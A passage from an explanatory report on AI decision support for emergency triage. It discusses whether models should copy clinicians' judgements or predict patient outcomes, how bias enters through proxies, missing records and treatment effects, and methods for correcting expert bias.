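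Designers also argue that averaging medics' decisions only hides the choice of values. If half of all medics would stay with a patient and half would search for others, a system trained on their combined decisions still has to do one or the other. A profile at least shows which preference the system follows, and a commander or hospital can object to a high score for affiliation more easily than to a pattern hidden in a million records.

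Much of the case against these systems comes from general work on delegation and from the designers' own warnings. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate must consider how accurate an agent's beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as how closely its values match their own. In the Moment's trust score mainly measures how closely values match. A system could share a medic's priorities perfectly and still fail to recognise internal bleeding. The paper also concludes that trusting an agent with every problem it might face would require near-perfect agreement on values, and In the Moment's correlations and accuracy figures are far from showing that.

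Copying a medic also lets one person's preferences affect more patients. A medic who favours the unit's own soldiers can triage only so many people in a day, but a system with that medic's profile could triage patients at every aid post at once. Patients have no say in whose profile the system uses. Two people with the same wound could get different priorities because one aid post's system copied a loyal medic and the other's copied an impartial one.

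Disagreement among experts does not make all their answers equally acceptable. Medics may disagree over whether to stay or search because there are good reasons for both. They may also disagree over whether a thief deserves prompt treatment, but a health service can decide that being a thief should not affect a patient's triage. DARPA's approach treats both disagreements as differences between trusted people, and its alignment score does not distinguish between them.

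Cohn and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that a system that relied too heavily on one person's style could depart from medical standards and raise questions about who was accountable for the results. They recommend that personal profiles add to official doctrine without overriding it. If that doctrine ranked patients by medical need, the system would have to put the more seriously injured thief first, and it could use a medic's view of merit only to choose between patients whose injuries were equally urgent.

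## Training on what happened to patients instead of on nurses' scores

Designers of triage software can train a model to predict outcomes after triage, such as intensive care, emergency surgery or death, instead of copying nurses' scores. The software then converts the predicted risk into a triage level. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins University who led the Brazilian study of ESI accuracy, works on such a tool. He has warned in the newsletter ED Management that copying past decisions repeats their bias.

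Researchers already judge nurses' scores by the treatment patients later received. The weaknesses of that method matter more when it is used to train a model, because the model repeats them with every new patient.

### From predicted risk to a triage level

Hinson's tool, TriageGO, went into use at Johns Hopkins Hospital in October 2016 and later at other US hospitals. Teeple, Smith and colleagues describe its three models in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*. One predicts whether the patient will be admitted, another whether the patient will have an emergency procedure within 12 hours of leaving the department, and the third whether the patient will have a "critical outcome", meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. All three use the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means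 of arrival, but not race.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that recommends level 1 for patients whose predicted risk of a critical outcome or an emergency procedure is 15% or more. A cut-off of 10% separates level 2 from level 3. For less urgent patients, the level depends on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level and the reasons for it within seconds, and can overrule it.

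Suppose a 62-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure arrives with vague chest pressure and normal vital signs. This table gives invented figures for past patients with records like hers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses chose level 2 | 40% | 55% |
| Nurses chose level 3 | 60% | 45% |
| Level from a model that copies the nurses' likeliest choice | 3 | 2 |
| Had an emergency procedure | 12% | 12% |
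| Level from a model that predicts outcomes | 2 | 2 |

The copying model puts the woman on level 3 because most nurses did. The outcome model leaves out the nurses' doubts about women and puts her on level 2 because 12% of women like her needed a procedure, such as opening a blocked artery.

In reality, men with chest pain have heart attacks more often than women with chest pain. If 9% of the women and 12% of the men had needed a procedure, the outcome model would have put the woman on level 3 and a similar man on level 2. Training on outcomes can remove a mistaken belief about women's risk, but it keeps a true difference in risk. A hospital still has to decide whether that difference should affect who waits.

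Outcome models can also lower a patient's priority. A nurse may assign ESI level 2 to a patient with a very painful broken wrist. That patient will almost certainly go home without emergency surgery, so a model trained only on TriageGO's three outcomes would probably recommend level 4 or 5.

### An outcome that reduced bias and one that caused it

A model can be trained to predict pain as the outcome. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from knee damage that the grades miss. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

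Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from features of the knee that standard grading misses. A model trained to copy the grades would have missed them too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* notes that the team took a new approach by building its algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found the opposite effect in commercial software that selected patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, quotes industry estimates that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The software in the study used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Care for sicker people usually costs more, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software rated sick Black patients as healthier than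 they were. The study covered 49,618 primary care patients at one hospital, 6,079 of them Black. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. A hospital that checked its predictions against actual costs would have missed the problem, which was the choice of cost as the outcome to predict. The same paper tests a way of comparing possible outcomes before training, using data on 1,024 patients (3% of those available) to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that Obermeyer's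 result concerns one algorithm at one medical centre, and adds that Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

Training on pain reduced a bias but training on cost created one, although neither model learned from clinicians' opinions of how ill patients were. Before training a triage model on an outcome, designers need to check whether equally ill patients from different groups are equally likely to have that outcome in their records.

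### TriageGO in three emergency departments

The main evidence from routine use comes from three emergency departments at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, which introduced TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* compares the 180 days before each department introduced TriageGO with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
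| Patients on level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients on level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to TriageGO. Hospitals often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to fast-track areas, so moving more people to those levels can shorten stays. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space.

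The tool mainly moved patients to less urgent levels. Whether that was safe depends on how ill those patients turned out to be, which these figures don't measure. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), an advertisement for a webinar by the researchers, calls the change "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-level patients. But 18.7% is only the relative fall in level 3's share of patients, from 48.8% to 39.7%.

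The advertisement also lists a 33% reduction in time to initial care and a 17.3% reduction in time to care for critically ill patients. It claims that severe illness was detected more accurately, especially in marginalised groups, but gives no detection rates for any group.

Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) report the results on equity in a three-page paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and drew on this paper to project fewer missed critical illnesses among some racial and ethnic minorities and among people with limited English. They stress that nobody has observed these reductions, and they project no such gains by sex or age.

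Ashour and colleagues rate the Yale study at serious risk of bias because it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The COVID-19 pandemic was changing who came to hospital in those years, which could account for some of the difference. The researchers also have commercial ties to the product. Three of the equity paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, the company behind TriageGO, and Scott Levin, the corresponding author of the 2026 analysis, works for its parent company, Danaher.

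### TriageGO's errors by race

Teeple and colleagues, some of whom also worked for Beckman Coulter, rebuilt TriageGO's models from 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins and published error rates by race. The cut-offs for predicted risk were 20% for admission and 10% for a critical outcome. In this table, a missed patient is one who had the outcome but whose predicted risk was below the cut-off. A false alarm is a patient above the cut-off who did not have the outcome.

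| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions missed | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| False alarms for admission | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| Critical outcomes missed | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| False alarms for critical outcomes | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The models missed a larger share of admissions among Black patients than among White patients, but a smaller share of critical outcomes. Both differences are small, and the rates are not adjusted for age, although the White patients were five years older on average.

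The overall miss rate is more worrying, because the critical-outcome model, used alone, missed about two-thirds of the patients who died or went straight to intensive care. The other two models may have flagged some of them. In the Boston study by Nguyen, nurses gave low priority to only 14% of critically ill patients under 65. But they also put 31% of the other patients under 65 on level 1 or 2, while the model raised a false alarm for 3% to 4%. With a lower cut-off, the model would miss fewer critically ill patients but raise more false alarms.

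Gaps in medical records also caused errors. In about 36% of visits the patient's list of medical problems was empty at triage, and the software cannot distinguish an empty list from good health. When Teeple and colleagues used the list as it stood at the end of the visit, missed admissions fell to 27.3% for Black patients and 22.6% for White patients. Some of the added illnesses may have begun during the visit, and a triage tool could not have used those. Black patients were more likely to have an empty list even at the end of the visit (24.1% of visits, compared with 20.4%). If their illnesses are recorded less fully, a model will underrate their risk even when it is trained to predict a fair outcome.

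### Other studies of outcome prediction

Models usually rank patients by risk better than triage scales do. Ashour and colleagues combined four studies of critical illness in adults. When only one of two patients became critically ill, the models ranked that patient higher about 87% of the time, compared with 74% to 80% for conventional triage. But a model that ranks patients well may still use unsafe cut-offs, and few studies check whether one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually becomes critically ill. The reviewers graded the methods of 14 prediction studies and found a low risk of bias in only one.

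Mount Sinai compared a model with its nurses at seven hospitals, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. For nearly 50,000 visits, more than 500 nurses and a model trained on over a million earlier visits predicted who would be admitted. The model was accurate alone, and adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve it. The study did not test the safety of triage levels. Dana Sax, who led the Kaiser studies, is also developing a tool to predict critical illness or admission, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from AHRQ, a US government agency.

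A randomised trial could provide stronger evidence than these comparisons, but the largest recent one is hard to rely on. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults to the ESI, the Manchester system or Infermedica, a commercial AI system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester. By the usual calculation, the narrow margin of error implies that about 6% of the Manchester patients (roughly 370 out of 6,000) died there, which is implausibly high for general emergency care. Infermedica also grew out of a symptom checker, so the trial does not isolate the effect of training a system on what happened to patients.

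### When the outcome is a doctor's decision

Hospital admission is a convenient outcome to predict because it is common, but it depends on a doctor's judgement. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained one model with race as an input and one without, using 376,211 visits from the Boston records in MIMIC-IV. Both models used the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, mode of arrival and triage level.

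Adding race to the model raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. It barely changed overall accuracy. Boston's doctors had evidently admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar records. The model lowers the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic patients whether or not they were less ill.

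TriageGO does not use race as an input, which removes its direct effect, but proxies for race can preserve part of that effect. Licoppe's models included the nurse's triage level among their inputs. A model with this input can pick up nurses' bias even though it is trained on outcomes.

Russon, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues warn in *AI-Driven Emergency Patient Flow Optimization* that biased admission decisions can distort what models learn. They cite the US survey analysed by Zhang and colleagues, in which Black adults were less likely than White adults to be admitted but more likely to die. A model trained on admissions in such records would learn to rate Black patients as less urgent than White patients, while one trained on deaths would learn to rate them as more urgent.

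Doctors also decide who goes to intensive care, and *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* acknowledges that hospitals may use different criteria. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, used the Boston records to estimate how high a patient's risk of death had to be before doctors chose intensive care. The estimated threshold was 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. At a 4.8% risk, a man would therefore go to intensive care and count as a critical outcome, while a woman would go to an ordinary ward and count only if she died. A model trained on these records would rate the man as more urgent.

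The difference in thresholds is small, and Sadhuka and colleagues say their method cannot explain it. They also found that nurses gave men more urgent triage levels than women with the same estimated risk of death. In these records, then, the nurses' scores and the intensive care decisions are skewed in the same direction.

### Deaths that hospitals do not see

Death does not depend on a doctor's opinion, but the Boston records include deaths only among admitted patients, so they miss a patient who is sent home and dies the next day. Designers can leave out everyone who went home, or assume that they all survived. If doctors wrongly send home more patients from one group, assuming survival makes that group look safer than it is.

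Sadhuka and colleagues propose a model that learns to predict doctors' decisions and patients' deaths together. It allows for signs that doctors notice but do not record, such as slurred speech. In simulated data, where the researchers knew every outcome, it gave the higher risk to the right patient in 79% of pairs, compared with 72% for a standard model trained only on known outcomes and 74% for one that assumed patients with unknown outcomes survived. However, the method assumes that doctors admit patients when their risk of death passes a fixed threshold, while doctors also admit people who need surgery or have nobody to look after them at home.

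Patients who leave before seeing a doctor often have no recorded outcome. At Johns Hopkins, 15.1% of Black patients and 12.6% of White patients left this way.

### When treatment prevents the harm

Good care can make a dangerous condition look safe in outcome data. Suppose 20 of every 100 people with a severe allergic reaction would die or need intensive care if they had to wait. Nurses recognise the danger and get them epinephrine within minutes, so only one does. A model trained on these outcomes estimates the risk at 1% and recommends a low priority. If staff followed that advice, up to 19 more patients in every 100 would die or need intensive care.

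In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from pneumonia patients' records that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous with pneumonia that they usually sent patients who had both straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives.

Unequal treatment can therefore bias an outcome model in favor of the group that received worse care. Suppose men and women have the same dangerous illness, but nurses see men sooner, so 2% of men and 6% of women die. A model that copied the nurses would give men priority, while one trained on deaths would give women priority because the delays had killed more of them. That would partly compensate for the nurses' bias, but the model would treat the effect of slower care as a difference in illness. If the hospital then started treating women sooner, fewer of them would die, and a model retrained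 on the new records would lower their priority again.

Designers can avoid some of this by counting urgent treatment as an outcome. The allergic patients would then count as critical because they needed epinephrine, but the outcome would again depend on a clinician's decision. Counting only deaths avoids that problem but misses the harm that treatment prevented.

### Rare outcomes in small groups

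Deaths are also too rare to reveal much about small groups. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 visits and 300 of them (0.3%) end in death. Asian patients made up 4.5% of the visits that Licoppe and colleagues studied. If they made up the same share at this hospital and died at the same rate as other patients, there would be about 14 deaths among them on average, but chance alone could easily make the number anything from 7 to 21. A model could wrongly learn from so few cases that Asian patients are at unusually high or low risk.

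Testing such a model is just as difficult. The published error rates in the Johns Hopkins study imply that only about 60 White patients in the test data had an emergency procedure. The model missed 96% of those procedures, compared with 88% of Black patients' procedures. Among 60 patients, 8 percentage points is about five people, and dividing the patients further by age, sex or language would leave very few to compare in each group.

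A designer can get more cases by combining records from many hospitals, although their criteria for intensive care may differ. The other option is to predict a more common outcome, such as admission. In the Boston records, 37% of visits ended in admission, so even small groups have thousands of examples, but each example records a doctor's decision to admit.

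## Correcting bias while keeping the expert's judgement

A model trained on what happened to patients avoids copying nurses' mistakes, but it also loses whatever the nurses knew and never wrote down. Other corrections for bias can lose this knowledge too. The size of the loss depends on how much experts know beyond the record and how much better some experts are than others.

### What a correction could throw away

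*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether clinicians know something that isn't in the recorded data. The test uses pairs of patients with matching records. If a doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment, swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If doctors knew nothing beyond the record, swaps would improve the results as often as they worsened them.

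The team applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals. The record consisted of the nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that includes blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharge counted as correct if the patient survived the next 30 days without a hospital admission.

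In 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other 956, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A split of 42 to 2 would almost never arise by chance, so the doctors could tell apart patients with identical scores.

Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55%. A rule of admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have made the right decision for 60%. It would also have admitted 98% of those who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. An expert can therefore be less accurate than a simple formula and still know something that the formula leaves out.

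Some of what the doctors knew beyond the nine facts may have been information that a fuller record could include, such as the patient's age and whether the patient takes blood thinners. Admitted patients may also be treated for bleeding that might have stopped at home, which makes the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome.

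In the Mount Sinai comparison described earlier, by contrast, nurses' forecasts of admission did not improve a model's. The nurses were right in 81.6% of visits and the model in 85.4%, according to the clinical reference service Epocrates. Experts probably add less to a model's forecasts when the record is fuller.

### How much triage nurses differ

Chan and Gruber (2019), in *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department*, analysed about 11 million emergency visits by American veterans. Among patients who arrive at similar times, chance largely decides which triage nurse each one sees, so differences in death rates between nurses' patients should reflect differences between the nurses. For patients at some risk of death, having a nurse one standard deviation worse than average made death 20% more likely.

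The nurses' effect on waiting times and their choice of ESI levels explained up to 80% of these differences. Chan and Gruber conclude that software should copy good decisions instead of average ones. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation* (Chan and Gruber, 2020), a later study of 108 emergency departments, found that sicker patients strikingly often waited longer than healthier ones.

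Woodworth and Holmes, in *Just a Minute*, used sprained ankles to identify strict nurses in 187,149 visits to one American hospital. Sprained ankles are easy to recognise and similar to one another, so nurses should all give them about the same level. The researchers called a nurse strict if the nurse's median level for a sprained ankle was 4 or 5. Patients on the border between levels 2 and 3 waited about nine minutes longer if they happened to get a strict nurse.

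Practitioners also differ in how often they undertriage patients. *Association of Practitioner Interfacility Triage Performance* covers 124,008 severely injured older patients seen by 25,376 practitioners at hospitals that were not trauma centres. Differences between practitioners accounted for 40.6% of the variation in undertriage, slightly more than differences between hospitals did.

These studies measure skill or strictness, not bias between groups. A nurse whose patients survive unusually often may still underrate women's chest pain, so a system that copies the best nurse can preserve that nurse's bias. Averaging over all nurses instead can discard the best nurses' skill.

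### Five methods and what each one loses

Earlier sections described changes to the model, such as retraining it on sex-neutral records, hiding the patient's group in the prompt, or training on outcomes. The five methods in this table change which human judgements the model learns from or who checks the result.

| Method | What it discards | Evidence in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Screen experts with paired cases | The knowledge of the experts who fail | Paired cases have measured bias in groups of staff, but not to choose an expert to copy |
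| Subtract an estimated group shift | Any real difference between groups that the expert noticed | Estimates of the shift exist, but no published test of the correction |
| Copy a panel | Insights that only a minority have | Tested for accuracy; the best evidence on bias concerns treatment advice |
| Flag cases for a second look | Little, but it takes staff time | Tested for accuracy |
| Retrain the experts first | Some of their old habits, good or bad | A randomised trial with real patients, all aged 65 or over |

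### Screening an expert before copying

A designer could look for an expert's bias in past records, or test the expert with paired cases in which both patients have the same illness. Testing with pairs takes far fewer cases than searching records, because matching the illness removes most of the ordinary variation between patients.

Suppose an expert rates women 0.05 of a level less urgent than men with the same need. Among patients with similar records, the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formulas are:

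*patients in each group = 2 × 7.85 × (0.5 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,570*

*pairs = 7.85 × (0.3 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 280*

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The 0.3 is the standard deviation of the difference between an expert's two answers to the same case. Both 0.3 and 0.5 are assumptions. Smaller shifts quickly become impractical to detect.

| Expert's shift, in levels | Patients needed in each group | Pairs needed |
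|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 390 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 39,200 | 7,100 |

One expert's records will rarely be enough to reveal that expert's bias. The veterans' study by Vigil and colleagues averaged about 465 visits per nurse. Even if half of those patients were Black and half White, a nurse's records could reliably reveal only a gap of 0.13 or more, and the average gap between Black and White men was 0.08. In the study of injured older patients, each practitioner had about five cases. Even with more records, a gap may reflect something the nurse saw but did not record, rather than bias.

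Paired cases avoid that problem but still take time. In *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2025), physicians spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each simulated case. At that pace, an expert would need about 25 hours to judge 280 pairs, preferably spread over weeks to avoid recognising the second version of a case. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) assesses a simulation for measuring doctors' decisions in trauma triage. A designer could adapt such a tool by adding pairs of patients who differ only in sex or race.

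Borderline cases would reveal a bias with fewer pairs but, like Coisy's case of chest pain, would overstate the expert's shift for ordinary patients. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (the South African Triage Scale), 34 raters split almost evenly between high and low urgency on four cases. For one patient, 18 raters chose green, the least urgent colour, and 16 chose orange, the second most urgent. A case like this would suit a screening test.

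Choosing the fairest of several experts is also difficult, because chance can make some look fairer than they are. Suppose ten experts all have a shift of 0.05 against women and each completes 50 pairs. The fairest-looking of the ten will on average show no shift, so the designer would copy an expert who is just as biased as the rest. Testing the chosen expert again on new pairs would help to catch this.

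Screening experts for bias preserves everything the chosen expert knows, including the unrecorded signs they use to make decisions. The main drawback is that the fairest expert may not be the most skilled. Screening can also miss a bias that appears only with real patients, such as impatience with someone who struggles to describe their pain.

### Subtracting the group shift

A designer could estimate how far bias shifts an expert's scores and remove that shift before training, rather than reject the expert. For example, if an expert rates women 0.2 of a level less urgent than they should be, on a scale where 1 is most urgent, the designer subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score. This keeps the expert's rankings among women and among men, so it preserves most of the expert's knowledge.

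The correction does harm if bias did not cause the gap. In the earlier example, an unbiased nurse gave level 2 only to patients who were grey and sweating. More men than women had those signs, so men averaged 2.5 and women 2.7. Subtracting 0.2 from the women's scores would create a bias against men, because a grey, sweating woman would get 1.8 and a man with the same signs 2.0.

The estimate should therefore come from paired cases rather than records. The 0.08 gap in the veterans' records, for example, may be larger or smaller than the nurses' bias.

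Estimates for a single expert are also unreliable. With 465 patients split evenly between two groups, an unbiased expert would appear to have a shift of at least 0.05 in either direction more than a quarter of the time, and the designer would then correct an error that does not exist.

A single correction may not suit every patient either. If an expert underrates women's chest pain but rates their injuries fairly, subtracting the average shift corrects chest pain too little and moves injured women ahead of equally injured men. Estimating the shift separately for each complaint would solve this, but each estimate needs its own set of pairs.

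Triage levels are also whole numbers, so subtracting 0.08 from level 3 changes nothing, because 2.92 rounds back to 3. For the correction to have any effect, the designer would have to move about 8 in every 100 patients to the next more urgent level. It makes the most sense to move the patients closest to the boundary, but that requires a model that predicts how likely each level is.

### Copying a panel

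Whether a panel helps depends on how many people share an error, as with the majority votes described earlier. For example, the more nurses who underrate a woman with vague chest pain, the less likely a randomly chosen panel is to correct the error by majority vote.

| Nurses who underrate her | One nurse is wrong | Panel of three is wrong | Panel of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% |
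| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) makes a related calculation for systems that learn from whichever expert handles a case. If 70% of the experts are biased against one group and 30% against the other, its formula gives a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy between the groups. A model trained on those experts' answers can inherit the gap.

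A hospital rarely has several nurses triage the same patient, so a panel usually means extra work. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe a way to find agreement in ordinary records, where one expert judged each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and pick out the cases it predicts with near certainty. They then check whether giving extra weight to any one expert would change the prediction. If it would, the apparent agreement may be one person's habit. They train the final model on the experts' decisions where many experts seem to agree, and on outcomes elsewhere.

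In triage, such a model could learn from nurses that a severe allergic reaction is urgent, even though prompt treatment makes it look safe in the outcome data. It would rely on outcomes for cases where nurses disagree, such as vague chest pain, and so would discard the judgement of any nurse who is unusually good at these difficult cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline, not on triage. An existing type of model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, so it missed other dangers that the call workers recognised. Learning from the workers' agreement made the model significantly more precise on those cases. But the researchers warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the records alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing the experts' agreed decisions across groups, since a difference would be a warning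 sign of shared bias, though not proof.

Colleagues can also influence one another before the final decision. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021) showed 840 clinicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actor was either a White man or a Black woman, and both used the same script. Clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem, chose one of four treatments, and had two chances to revise both answers. Some worked alone, while others saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues before each revision.

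At first, 22% of clinicians correctly recommended immediate referral to an emergency department for the White man, and 14% did so for the Black woman. Among clinicians who saw colleagues' estimates, the share recommending it for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, and no significant gap remained. The gap did not close among clinicians who reconsidered on their own. The clinicians with the least accurate estimates revised them most, so the more accurate clinicians had more influence than they would in a simple average.

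This is encouraging, but each patient group had only one actor, and the video changed the patient's race and sex together. Even after the exchange, about three-quarters of the clinicians did not choose the right treatment for the Black woman. The method also would not correct a risk estimate that everyone gets wrong in the same direction.

The experiment also suggests that a model could keep an expert's judgement by learning from their first risk estimates instead of their treatment choices. The clinicians' first estimates were about equally accurate for both patients, and the gap appeared only in the treatments they chose, so a model trained on the estimates would have copied less bias.

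### Flagging cases for a second look

Software can also prompt a second look when something seems wrong but leave the decision with the nurse, who can still use signs that the record lacks. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* tested a system that advises triage officers and explains its advice in words. Triage errors involving critically ill patients occurred in 0.9% of cases with the system and 1.2% under the usual method. A lower overall error rate does not by itself mean a smaller gap between groups.

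How flagging affects bias depends on what the model was trained on. Suppose most nurses wrongly give level 3 to a woman with vague chest pain, and a model trained on their scores predicts level 3. When a careful nurse correctly gives her level 2, the model flags that decision but not the others' mistakes. Its flags could therefore pressure the fairest nurses to conform. A model trained on outcomes would produce better flags, if those outcomes are fair.

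Another option is to run a model on each case twice, changing only the patient's sex, and flag the case if the triage level changes. At the flip rates found in Bordeaux and Boston, this would flag about 84 and 282 of every 1,000 patients, respectively. Staff would spend much of their time on cases where the level changed only because the model was uncertain.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up to the study of bleeding patients, proposes using expert judgement where an algorithm cannot tell patients apart. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest instead that people decide the kinds of case that experts judge consistently, while the model specialises in the rest. For triage, the first approach seems safer for a patient whose danger is visible only in person, because it brings in a human when the recorded data cannot distinguish that patient from others.

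A second look also works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. A second nurse who shares the first one's belief about women's chest pain will make the same decision, even when the software flags the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people sometimes follow software too readily and sometimes dismiss it when it is useful.

### Retraining the experts first

The remaining method is to improve the experts' decisions before an AI system learns to imitate them. The strongest evidence comes from Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, who developed the video game *Night Shift* for doctors at hospitals that are not trauma centres, where they must decide which injured patients to transfer. The player is a young emergency doctor who sees what happens to patients after a wrong decision and solves puzzles in under 90 seconds with little clinical information. In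 earlier laboratory trials, the game improved doctors' use of transfer guidelines by 11% to 18%.

*Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines* (Mohan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the game in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 800 emergency physicians to the game or to their usual education. The game group played for two hours at the start and 20 minutes each quarter. Over a year, the researchers used insurance claims to follow the physicians' injured patients aged 65 or over. The table also shows results from a simulation that many of the same physicians completed near the start.

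| | Game | Usual education |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: severely injured patients not transferred | 22% | 38% |
| Simulation: transferred patients who had only minor injuries | 39% | 34% |
| Real patients: severely injured patients not transferred | 49% | 57% |

After adjustment, the difference among real patients was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 13). Overtriage did not rise, and the combined rate of death and readmission did not clearly change. The trial included only 1,738 severely injured patients, about two per physician, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths.

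The game reduced undertriage among patients 65 or over, a group that doctors often undertriage. But the trial included no younger patients, so it could not measure whether the gap between older and younger patients narrowed.

Mohan and colleagues used the simulation to separate the doctors' ability to recognise severe injuries from their willingness to transfer patients when unsure. The game improved recognition slightly and increased willingness considerably. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the change in willingness alone would have cut undertriage from about 37% to 23%, while better recognition alone would have cut it only to 32%.

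This distinction matters when a model copies experts, because a designer who wants the model to transfer more patients can lower its cut-off without retraining anyone. Better recognition is more useful because it gives the model better examples to learn from. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making* reports that Mohan sees some sign of better recognition in the absence of extra overtriage among real patients.

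The benefit was strongest within 30 days of playing and then faded until the next session. A designer who wanted to train an AI system to imitate the retrained doctors would do best to use their decisions from those first weeks, because records from before the training would contain the old habits and records from several months later might contain many of them again.
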